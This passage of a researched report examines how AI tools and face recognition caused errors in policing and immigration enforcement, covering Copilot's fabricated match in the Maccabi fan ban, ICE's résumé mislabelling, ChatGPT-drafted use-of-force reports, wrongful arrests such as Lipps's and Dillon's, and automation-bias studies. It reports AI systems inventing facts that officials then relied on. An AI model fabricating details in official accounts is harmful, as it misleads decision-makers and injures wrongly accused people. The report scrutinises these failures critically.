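The harm fell on a group, since all of the club's supporters lost the chance to attend. It is less clear how much of that harm came from Copilot. HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) reports that the inspectors received about 200 documents after requesting them from the force, the city council and the national football policing unit. The National (2026) reports that the inspectors found eight inaccuracies in the force's report, and it attributes only the West Ham match to Copilot. The others included an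 inflated number of Dutch police at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam and a claim that the fans had links to the Israeli army.

Several of these inaccuracies made Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous, and the Home Secretary told Parliament that the police had overstated the threat from the fans while understating the risk to them. The fabrication probably went uncorrected because it supported a case that officers were already making. The authorities might well have imposed the ban without it.

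Guildford retired in January 2026. The Independent Office for Police Conduct began investigating how the force gathered its evidence. GB News' *West Midlands Police used AI to support Maccabi fan ban* reports that the inspectors found no evidence of antisemitic motives.

### Recruits whom ICE's software took for police officers

A wrong label caused problems within ICE in 2025, when the agency was trying to hire 10,000 officers. Recruits with law enforcement experience could take a four-week online course. Everyone else was supposed to spend eight weeks at ICE's academy in Georgia, learning immigration law and how to handle a gun.

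ICE used an AI tool to sort job applicants' résumés. According to two law enforcement officials in NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026), the tool flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. It classed most of the new applicants as experienced, though many had never worked for a police force. ICE noticed the mistake more than a month into the hiring campaign and began to review résumés by hand.

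Accounts of the consequences differ. The officials said that the error had sent many recruits to field offices without proper training, but that these offices give further training before anyone goes out on the street. DHS called it a "technological snag" that affected about 200 people, all of whom then went to the academy for the full course. In a statement to The Daily Beast (*ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*), the department said that this was less than 2 percent of 12,000 hires and that nobody went on enforcement duty without appropriate training.

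One of the officials told NBC News that ICE hadn't really met its target of adding 10,000 officers on the street in 2025, because it had to bring mislabelled recruits back for more training. That explanation is hard to reconcile with DHS's figures, which imply that the error didn't affect 11,800 hires.

Neither account shows that a mislabelled recruit hurt or wrongly arrested anyone. NBC News notes that the ICE officer who shot Renee Good in Minneapolis had been with the agency for more than ten years, so the screening error played no part in her death. ICE's deliberate choices about training may have mattered more than the software. In December 2026, the DHS inspector general found that the department had abandoned longstanding training safeguards to meet its hiring targets (ABC News, *Watchdog finds ICE ‘weakened officer readiness’ by sharply cutting training*, 2026).

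It's also uncertain whether the tool was a language model. Flagging every résumé with the word "officer" is what a simple keyword search would do, and a modern language model would be unlikely to confuse a compliance officer with a policeman. FedScoop reports that ICE has since retired an AI résumé screener, but the inventory lists that tool's first use as January 2026, after the error, so it may be a different tool. The case is good evidence that ICE acted on an AI tool's labels for weeks before anyone noticed they were wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often language models get labels wrong.

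### A use-of-force report from a sentence and some pictures

In October 2025 a federal agent in the Chicago area gave ChatGPT several images and a brief sentence about an encounter, and asked it to write the narrative for a report. His body camera recorded this, and the video became evidence in a lawsuit that journalists, protesters and clergy had brought over immigration agents' use of force against them.

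Judge Sara Ellis mentioned the video in a footnote to her opinion in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*. Ellis (2025) wrote that if agents use ChatGPT for their use-of-force reports, this undermines their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

A use-of-force report needs more detail than an agent can give a language model in one sentence. American courts judge force by whether it was objectively reasonable, which depends heavily on what the particular officer saw and thought at the time. *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’* (Lauer, 2025) quotes the criminologist Ian Adams, who says that an agent who supplies so little is "begging it to make up facts". The model can fill in the missing details only with what usually happens in such encounters. It might describe a crowd growing hostile, people ignoring warnings and an officer fearing for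 his safety, all of which make force look justified.

Ellis found that body camera footage contradicted many reports. One agent wrote that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", but the video showed them just standing at least thirty feet away before agents fired pepper balls and tear gas. Other agents reported that a cyclist had thrown a bicycle at them, but in the video the agents took a protester's bicycle and threw it aside.

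These reports then misled people who relied on them. An official named Parra gave the court a sworn account of what Customs and Border Protection had done, and he testified that he had taken much of it from use-of-force reports. False statements in the reports thus became part of the government's evidence in federal court, whether a person or a language model had written them. Ellis decided that she couldn't rely on Parra's general descriptions of the protesters or of the agents' responses.

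The opinion does not show that ChatGPT wrote any of the false reports. Ellis says only that its use "may" explain their inaccuracy, and the footnote identifies one instance of it. People also gave her false accounts without using any software. Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol chief who led the operation, said that he threw tear gas after a rock hit him, then later admitted that the rock came afterwards. An agent who wants to justify unnecessary force can invent a hostile crowd without ChatGPT, but ChatGPT could make a false account faster to write and let the agent sign it without having consciously made it up.

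An appeals court later threw out Ellis's injunction against the agents. According to Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026), the majority called it "overbroad" and noted that the underlying case had been dismissed. Neither point concerns what the body camera recorded.

Software designed for police reports works differently. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a program that drafts incident reports. Lauer reports that such programs run on closed systems and rely mostly on the camera's audio, because the companies don't consider programs that use images effective enough. This removes one source of invented details, but the drafts can still omit important facts. If a suspect silently reaches into his jacket or raises his hands, the audio won't capture it, and the draft will lack a fact that could decide the case unless the officer adds it.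 A microphone also picks up bystanders and televisions, and a model could attribute their words to the wrong person.

The experts Lauer interviewed describe these drafts as a risk to accuracy, but they don't name anyone who was jailed because of a mistaken draft. Adams says few police departments have a policy on AI-written reports, and those that do often ban AI for use-of-force reports. Utah and California have begun to require labels on police reports written with AI, which would at least let a defence lawyer know what to ask about.

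### How precision translates into wrongly named people

Precision and recall would show how dangerous a language model is when an agency uses it to connect records with people. Precision is the share of the people it names who are correct matches. Recall is the share of the people it should have found that it did find. Recall corresponds roughly to the hit rate in a face search, and precision to the chance that a returned candidate is right.

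For every 1,000 people a model names, the number it names wrongly is 1,000 × (1 − precision):

| Precision | Wrongly named per 1,000 people named |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 95% | 50 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 50% | 500 |

A model can usually gain precision by giving up recall. Suppose an agency wants to know who runs 1,000 anonymous accounts that criticize it, and every owner could in principle be identified. If the model gives a name only when the clues are strong, it might name 500 people and get 450 right. Its precision is then 90 percent and its recall 45 percent, and 50 people come under suspicion for things they never wrote. If the agency requires a name for every account, the model might get 600 right. Recall rises to 60 percent, but precision falls to 60 percent, and 400 people are wrongly named.

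These numbers are invented, but they show why precision alone can't measure the harm. In the cautious version, the model correctly identifies 450 anonymous critics. If their posts were lawful, those correct results may do more damage than the 50 errors.

The inventory entries for the tip tool and ELITE give neither precision nor recall, so outsiders can't calculate how many tip summaries are misleading or how many extracted addresses belong to someone else. A general benchmark score wouldn't be enough to estimate these errors either, because clean test documents may be much easier to process than a faxed warrant with handwriting in the margin.

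Even a small error rate can produce many errors when the volume of cases is large. Mackler (2026) reports in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that ICE has hired 13 companies to find people's whereabouts, using commercial data and AI-assisted research, and that each may receive up to 50,000 cases a month. If one company sent ICE 50,000 locations in a month and 99 percent were correct, 500 would be wrong. The real number could be much lower, since the companies may receive fewer cases or not find everyone, and staff may catch some mistakes.

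Mackler also describes plans for nearly 30 contractors to look for deportation leads on social media, and an AI platform that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. She objects that 30 people can't meaningfully review so many posts. The software is meant to discard nearly all of them before the contractors see them, but if it wrongly flagged one post in a million, it would produce 8,000 false leads a day at full capacity, or more than 260 for each contractor.

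### Analogy and secrecy

None of these cases shows a language model causing the arrest or deportation of the wrong person. The West Midlands fabrication helped keep football supporters out of a stadium. The résumé error delayed some recruits' training, and the tool behind it may not have been a language model. The ChatGPT footnote raises the suspicion that the program contributed to false reports, but does not link it to any particular report.

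Mackler connects one well-known arrest with AI that analyses text. She calls the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist at Columbia University, an early test of a State Department programme that searches social media for foreigners who appear to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Khalil was the man the government wanted, so his case is an example of the danger of a tool that identifies people correctly.

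The argument that language models will lead to wrongful arrests therefore rests partly on an analogy with face search. The analogy is strong for the officers, who in both cases receive a lead that someone is supposed to check but may not have time to. It is weaker for the errors. Because a false face match picks out someone who looks like the suspect, testers can predict which groups will suffer most. But a merged record can pick out anyone named in the same document, and tests of face search don't measure how often that happens.

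The lack of such a case among these examples is also weak evidence that the tools are safe. If officers visit a man because a model extracted the wrong address, he has no obvious way to learn that a model was involved. Mackler describes a similar problem with a program that flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny. The immigration service doesn't tell applicants when the program has flagged them, and its officers need special permission to raise the findings in an interview, so applicants have little chance to correct an error.

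Outsiders can't rely on the inventory to fill the gap. According to its *Glossary*, it covers only "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, and DHS decides which uses are sensitive. According to Mackler, records that advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Entries can also be outdated. Until a July 2026 update, the inventory described ICE's translation service as not yet deployed, but FedScoop found that it had been operating since June 2025. As of August 2026, the advocacy group Just Futures Law was suing for records about ELITE.

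## Recorded wrongful arrests and detentions

Wrongful arrests after a face search are much better documented than harm from language models, largely because several of the people arrested have sued. The first American case to become widely known was Robert Williams's in Detroit. Police searched for a shoplifter's face, got a false match to Williams and put his photograph in a lineup. In January 2020 they arrested him and held him for about 30 hours. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his lawsuit, Detroit officers later admitted that the computer had got it wrong. Biometric Update reports that the city settled for $300,000 in 2024.

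### Angela Lipps

Cameras at several banks around Fargo, North Dakota, filmed a woman using a fake ID to steal money. An investigator ran a face search on the ID photograph, and the software returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps as a possible match. This account comes from the lawsuit Lipps later filed, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

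Accounts differed at first about which police force was responsible for the search. Fargo police said they had used face recognition with the right safeguards. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that their chief, Dave Zibolski, then discovered that the lead had come from a nearby department's software, not a state database. That department was in West Fargo, a separate city. According to PPC Land, it used Clearview AI, whose gallery holds more than 60 billion images copied from websites and social media. A gallery that size is likely to contain close lookalikes of almost anyone.

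West Fargo supplied the lead, and a Fargo detective requested the arrest warrant. Zibolski said his officers had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI". PPC Land reports that nobody from the Fargo department contacted Lipps before the arrest. Her lawyers say the investigation wasn't thorough and that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the bank video. Comparing Lipps with the video was important because the search had used only the ID. A fake ID can carry someone else's photograph, so even a correct match might not have identified the thief.

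Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025 outside her home in Tennessee, while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She was a 50-year-old grandmother who had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She spent more than two months in a Tennessee jail, partly while the authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so the false match may not explain all of her detention. North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond that she couldn't pay.

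She got out on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced the bank records and prosecutors dropped the charges. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that she left with four cents and no coat. She had lost her home, her car and other belongings, and her complaint describes continuing panic attacks and a fear of strangers.

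In March 2026 Zibolski admitted "investigative errors" and said the face recognition tool should not have been used. He apologized to the community but not to Lipps, according to Ratanpal (2026) in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. His interim successor told A&E that the investigation "could have been more complete" and that the department had adopted a formal face recognition policy. Lipps sued the city and the detective in September for $10 million. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent her from bringing the same claims again. One of her lawyers says the authorities still haven't stated that she had nothing to do with the fraud.

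### Three arrests from Jacksonville

Robert Dillon's arrest stemmed from an incident in November 2023, when a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. A police officer photographed the surveillance video with his phone as it played on a computer screen. Dillon's lawyers believe that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which serves the surrounding county, then searched for a match using these shadowed, low-resolution pictures. The sergeant reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was "a 93% match on facial features."

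Most of what follows comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in Dillon's lawsuit, so it is his side's account, though much of it cites police records. On the day he received the result, the investigating officer, from the city's own police, phoned Dillon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. Police later showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who said she was "100%" sure Dillon was the man. She had worked that night but had been busy and hadn't heard everything the man said. Police never showed the girl any photographs.

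The officer already had evidence that Dillon was not the suspect. The manager had told him that the suspect was a regular customer, which was unlikely for someone who lived 300 miles away. Automatic licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident, though he could have come in another car. The officer's warrant application omitted the plate reader result, the manager's remark about a regular customer, and Dillon's denial. The suspect had apparently ordered online or through an app, so the restaurant's records might have named him, but Dillon's lawyers believe that police never asked for them.

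A deputy arrested Dillon at home in August 2024, eight months after the phone call. Dillon spent the night in custody and raised bail by borrowing money and pledging the title to his truck. He couldn't work for about a month, fell behind on his rent and paid a lawyer several thousand dollars. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest, but his mugshot stayed online. Clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year, and he still avoids talking to children in public.

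Dillon's lawsuit, filed in June 2026, accuses the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office of failing to train officers. The office runs a Florida face search system that many police forces share. It told WUSF that the accusation was "patently false" and that liability rests solely with the officer who made the decision (*How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful*, 2026). Jacksonville Sheriff T.K. Waters told Action News Jax how he would respond to an officer who offered only a face match as probable cause, saying, "I would probably kick you out of my office."

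Waters's own office was responsible for a much longer detention. In April 2025 a man bought a car in a Jacksonville supermarket car park, then found out it was stolen. The seller had given him a fake Georgia ID. Action News Jax reports that an investigator ran the ID and video from the car park through the software, which returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, with a score of 85 percent. The buyer and his brother each picked Richardson from a photo lineup, and a judge found probable cause.

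Richardson's timesheets showed that he was at work in North Carolina, 400 miles away, when the man sold the car. He says that investigators never checked whether he had been in Florida. According to *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026), a North Carolina jail held him for 33 days and a Jacksonville jail held him for another 53. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026 after his lawyer provided the timesheets. He says that by then he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

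The sheriff's office described the score to Action News Jax as "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". This wording could seriously mislead people, because a similarity score of 85 percent doesn't mean there is an 85 percent chance that the photographs show the same person.

The third man, whom reporters call Nick, was a 38-year-old father of two. A Jacksonville deputy running a sting against adults who solicit children online relied on face recognition to identify a suspect instead of investigating fully, then arrested and interrogated Nick (Webster-Bass, 2026, *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*). The charges were soliciting a child online and unlawful use of a communication device, and he was innocent of both.

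Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports that the case cost Nick $45,000 and that a court order separated him from his daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the police report, but they did not. The deputy stayed off the Brady List, a roster of officers whose testimony prosecutors consider unreliable. A spokesman for the prosecutors said officers generally go on the list for offences such as dishonesty, "not for mistakes".

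### Mobile Fortify

The police in Dillon's case had weeks or months between the search and the arrest to check the result, but immigration agents who use Mobile Fortify get a result while the person is standing in front of them.

404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* draws on user manuals and other ICE material to describe a phone app used by ICE agents. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app compares it with about 200 million images. The app links databases from Customs and Border Protection, the State Department, the FBI and the states. It can show the agent a name, date of birth, nationality, "alien number" (the identifier that immigration authorities assign to a noncitizen) and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation. ICE could later add commercial databases.

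With this design, the app can match a face to the wrong person, or find the right person but display an outdated legal status. An agent who carefully compares the two faces may catch a wrong match, but the comparison cannot reveal that the status is outdated.

The app reportedly shows no confidence score, so an agent can't tell a close match from one that barely passed the threshold. Adding a score would help only if agents understood it. In Dillon's case the officer had a score of 93%, which made a poor lead look like strong evidence.

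During a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon, agents used ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, to scan a woman they had already detained, and it returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes the incident, based on a Customs and Border Protection official's testimony. The app didn't cause the detention, but the case shows how an error can escape notice. The conflicting names were an obvious warning that an agent who stopped after the first name would not have had.

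The app can also help someone whom agents have stopped. Agents in Chicago scanned the face of Jesus Gutiérrez, a US citizen who had no ID with him, and the result supported his account of who he was. Without the scan, they might have held him longer. But they had stopped him before the software confirmed his account, and if it had returned a false match, he would have had only his word to dispute it.

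Representative Bennie Thompson says ICE treats a match in the app as "definitive" even when a birth certificate contradicts it. The Department of Homeland Security has defended the app as lawful and says it uses a deliberately high matching threshold, but this leaves unclear whether an officer may set aside a birth certificate. Whatever the threshold was, the app still returned the two wrong names in Oregon.

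A birth certificate isn't perfect evidence either, because someone can forge one or carry another person's, so an officer may have good reason to check it. But Lipps and Richardson were freed because prosecutors were willing to trust documents over a match, bank records in Lipps's case and timesheets in Richardson's. If ICE follows the rule that Thompson described, a citizen whom the app misidentifies may be unable to correct the error on the spot, even with a genuine birth certificate.

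### Citizens flagged as noncitizens

Agencies can also get someone's legal status wrong without using facial recognition. The federal Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system checks immigration status and citizenship. Government offices first used it mainly to decide who could receive benefits. In 2025 the federal government connected it to Social Security records, which allowed states to check whole lists of registered voters.

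Social Security records don't always show that an immigrant has become a citizen. SAVE can therefore match a voter to the right record and still flag them as a noncitizen, an error that better matching software wouldn't fix.

Texas ran its list of more than 18 million voters through the system and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, received 97 of these names and found that about a quarter of those people had already given the state proof of citizenship, so at most about 75 percent were correctly flagged. If the same share held across Texas, about 680 citizens would have been wrongly flagged, though data from one county can't support a reliable statewide estimate.

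Either number is a tiny share of all voters, so an official could truthfully say that SAVE wrongly flags almost nobody. But for someone deciding what to do with a flagged name, it is more useful to know that at least a quarter of the people SAVE flagged in Travis County were citizens.

Flagged voters received letters asking for proof of citizenship, and those who didn't reply in time risked losing their registration. That is a much smaller harm than months in jail. The harm could grow if other agencies reused the flags, and ICE has already planned to feed its analysis of voter data into ELITE, the system its officers use to choose targets.

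### Fifteen known cases

By July 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States in which police had relied on an incorrect face search result. Everyone in a similar ACLU count in January 2024 was Black. That is no longer true, but Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Action News Jax that most of those arrested are people of colour and that Black people are the largest group.

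The count is a minimum, because wrongful arrests can take years to become public. Dillon's complaint gives both the date of arrest and the date of the first public report for twelve people:

| Person arrested | Police who made or requested the arrest | Arrest | Public report | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Feb 2019 | Dec 2020 | 22 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 | 12 |
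| Robert Williams | Detroit | Jan 2020 | June 2020 | 5 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland | June 2021 | April 2026 | 58 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | Aug 2021 | Jan 2025 | 41 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland | March 2022 | Feb 2023 | 11 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Louisiana | Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 | 2 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | Feb 2023 | Aug 2023 | 6 |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | Oct 2024 | Jan 2026 | 15 |
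| Trevis Williams | New York | April 2025 | Aug 2025 | 4 |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo | July 2025 | March 2026 | 8 |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | 6 |

Five of the twelve cases took a year or more to become public. If later cases follow the same pattern, some people whom police wrongly arrested in 2025 and 2026 are not yet in any count.

The total also varies by source. Nick's case became public after the complaint, and the complaint doesn't name Kylese Perryman, who says his arrest followed a mistaken face search. The ACLU of Minnesota sued on his behalf over the arrest. Jacksonville's prosecutors had identified two cases in which the sheriff's searches pointed to the wrong suspect, Richardson's and Dillon's, and Nick's brings the total there to at least three.

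Some cases never become public because police don't tell the defendant about the face search. In others, the defendant can't challenge the search. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives used a poor photograph in a face search that led them to Willie Allen Lynch, whom they arrested over a $50 sale of crack cocaine. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but the court didn't give him enough information about the search to contest it. It remains unknown whether he was right, so his arrest is hard to classify as wrongful or not.

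The known cases probably also overrepresent people with unusually good alibis. Lipps lived in Tennessee, Richardson was at work in North Carolina, Dillon lived 300 miles from the crime, and Reid had never been to the state where he was wanted. An innocent man who lives near the scene of a robbery and was home alone that evening has no comparable evidence. If he pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence, his case is counted in the statistics as a correct identification by the software.

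Even a complete list of wrongful arrests wouldn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many face-recognition searches American police run. By 2022, at least 196 agencies could use the Pinellas system, which held more than 38 million images. askhoma's *Wrongful Arrest Exposes Failures in One of the Oldest Police Face-Recognition Tools* reports that when researchers asked Pinellas Sheriff Bob Gualtieri whether his office audited searches for misuse, he answered, "No, not really." If police had run a million searches since 2019, 15 wrongful arrests would be one for every 67,000 searches. If they had run 100,000, it would be one for every 6,700, or one for every 670 if 90 percent of wrongful arrests had stayed hidden.

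So a police chief can't use the count to judge whether face search is riskier than other ways of finding suspects. It is better evidence of how false matches turn into arrests. In more than half of the 15 cases, the software suggested the wrong person and a witness then picked that person from a set of photographs.

### The comparison with eyewitnesses

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office cited the witnesses to defend Richardson's arrest. It objected to the phrase "police AI misidentification" and said it was wrong to assume that face recognition had been the deciding factor. Two people had each spent about 30 minutes with the car's seller, and they had picked out Richardson at different times.

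Defenders of face search argue more broadly from cases like this that human witnesses are also unreliable, and that police relied on them long before they had the software. The record supports them. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, found mistaken eyewitness identification in about 69 percent of some 375 American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. Many of those more than 250 people spent years in prison, while most of the known face search cases ended before trial.

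These totals don't show which method is more accurate. The DNA cases cover decades and mostly concern crimes such as rape, where the attacker may leave DNA. Face search is newer, and its errors are harder to prove in cases without DNA or a firm alibi. A fair comparison would measure how often each method leads to an innocent person's arrest in similar investigations.

The comparison also treats the witness and the software as alternatives, although police usually use them together. A lineup normally offers some protection against a witness with a poor memory. If the suspect is innocent and the witness guesses from six photographs, the chance of picking the suspect is one in six. Otherwise the witness picks a filler, someone the police already know is innocent. If two witnesses guess independently, the chance that both pick the suspect is one in 36.

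Using a face search to find a suspect weakens that protection, as Dillon's lawyers argue, because the software picks someone who resembles the culprit. The police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, and the fillers are likely to look less like the culprit than he does. If each witness has an 80 percent chance of picking an innocent lookalike, there is a 64 percent chance that both will. The sheriff's office had two witnesses who agreed, but both may have been responding to the same resemblance.

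The witnesses also made a mistake. After half an hour with the seller, either might have noticed that Richardson was a different man, and rejecting his photograph could have ended the case. But they would almost certainly never have seen it without the face search. Older methods produce wrong suspects too, though they often have some link to the crime, such as living nearby or knowing the victim. A face search can put anyone in the gallery into the lineup, including a man who was at work 400 miles away.

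## Why officers act on a wrong result

Human review does not always stop a false match from leading to an arrest. Police arrested Angela Lipps, Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson after someone had looked at the software's result and accepted it. Police forces and immigration agencies usually answer worries about false matches by saying that the software only suggests a name and a "human in the loop" makes the decision, according to the civil liberties site Privacy SOS. Few false matches would hurt anyone if officers reliably rejected them.

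### What the officer has to go on

An investigator who searches stored photographs sees the probe image beside one or more candidates. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that many systems also show a confidence score and information from each candidate's records, such as earlier arrests. An agent using Mobile Fortify reportedly gets no score but can look at the person. In both cases the quickest check is to compare two faces, but this check is weak because the software has already picked out a face that looks similar.

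People also find it hard to compare faces they don't know. *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested passport officers on comparing photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else. They did no better than students, and more experienced officers were no more accurate. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested a task closer to a police search, in which participants reviewed lists of candidates that an algorithm had picked from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day again did no better than students.

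An officer could also compare the candidate's height, tattoos, work records or whereabouts with what is known about the crime. This evidence is more useful than facial resemblance because the software hasn't already selected for it. But gathering it takes phone calls and sometimes days, while glancing at two photographs takes seconds.

A forensic examiner may study the same images for months, but an officer at a border may have only seconds. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite experiments in which people became worse at spotting mismatched faces under time pressure and over a long session. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people in a hurry also rely more on the algorithm. Software can add to the time pressure. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, write that employers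 who introduce it typically expect staff to decide faster, while still holding them responsible for the decisions.

It is harder to establish what happens to an officer who disagrees with the software, because none of the face-matching experiments described here put anyone's job at risk. The incentives probably favour agreement. An officer who rejects a correct match may have to explain why a suspect the computer named went free, while one who accepts a false match can say that the computer produced it and a colleague agreed.

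### Judging a face after seeing the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other available evidence. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured it with 376 volunteers in Maryland, 33 of whom they later excluded. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels gave no indication of whether the faces matched.

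Volunteers mistook two different people for the same person 19 percent of the time when they saw no label, 25 percent when the label was "same person", and 17 percent when it was "different people". Labels from a human had as much influence as labels from a computer, so a colleague who has already accepted the match may sway an officer as easily as the computer does.

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces a match, without making them worse at telling faces apart. Telling officers to look more carefully may therefore do little to remove the bias. The effect was fairly small. Unaided, people made 19 errors per hundred pairs of strangers, and the labels added about six, so much of the weakness of the human check comes from the difficulty of comparing faces.

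Stewart and Kukucka had 149 people, recruited online, play the part of facial examiners. In each of two tasks, participants compared a surveillance picture of a real suspect with three lookalikes, all presumably innocent, whom a face search had supposedly returned. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, but they were no more likely to name that man as the culprit.

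In the other task, the random information was biographical. Among participants who named a culprit, 51 percent chose the man with a supposed record of similar crimes, while 23 percent chose the man who had supposedly served in the Coast Guard. That should worry police forces that search custody photographs, because everyone in them has some history with the police. The experiment can't show that biography misleads people more than scores do, because one task used Black faces and the other used white ones. Most participants also did badly on a test of whether they had paid attention. Still, 74 percent in the first task and 57 percent in the second accused an innocent man when they could have answered "none of them".

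Evidence from working police officers is thinner. Researchers from the University of Essex observed the Metropolitan Police's trials of live face recognition in London. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites their finding that officers judged the computer's matches correct at three times the true rate. Computer Weekly reports that the researchers also saw a "presumption to intervene", meaning officers tended to stop people the system had flagged. The trials involved real stops but had no comparison group without the software. Some officers may have doubted a match and stopped the person anyway to check.

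Experiments on legal decisions provide even less direct evidence. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made mock parole decisions with advice from an AI. They agreed with the advice 58.9 percent of the time, and 56.6 percent when they also saw explanations about fairness, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither figure measures automation bias by itself, because participants would have made some of the same decisions without the advice.

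People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a tool make errors ignore it even when it is right. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), people judged faces more accurately with an algorithm's help, but they often failed to correct its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. The person and the algorithm together did worse than the algorithm alone. People are poor at judging when to trust an algorithm, so they trust it too much in some cases and too little in others.

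### Reviewers who catch the errors

The best evidence for human review comes from Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, a study sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security. They ran four commercial algorithms on high-quality, passport-style photographs and collected pairs of strangers whom the algorithms rated as very similar. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged nine of these pairs and three pairs that showed the same person.

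The volunteers rejected about 91 percent of the false matches that would pass only a loose threshold, and 79 percent of those that would pass a strict one. But they also failed to recognize a third of the true matches, so police who relied on their judgments would miss many real suspects. Officers normally see the algorithm's decision, but the volunteers did not, and they had far better pictures than a security camera provides. Among algorithms of similar accuracy, one algorithm's false matches fooled reviewers nearly twice as often as another's.

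*Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that trained examiners and "super-recognizers", people with an unusual natural talent for faces, both outperform the general population. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler and colleagues, 2023) found that examiners decide slowly and don't lean towards either "same person" or "different people", while super-recognizers decide quickly and confidently and lean towards "same person". That leaning is dangerous when a wrong match can send someone to jail.

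Some people without such training also work well with an algorithm. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average person helped by an algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone, but a skilled subgroup did better. Outside face recognition, Adensamer and Klausner cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child welfare hotline staff noticed when a risk score was wrong and responded appropriately. The staff were professionals making a judgment they already knew how to make, unlike an agent holding up a phone in the street.

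Few users of police face search have comparable training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, finding that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Across seven agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches. The experiments with volunteers are therefore probably a better guide to how well human review usually works than the results from trained examiners, which show how well it could work.

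### Whether better software makes people check less

A more accurate program gives its reviewers fewer errors to find, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people checked pairs of faces. Participants missed about 25 percent of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50 percent when only a tenth were.

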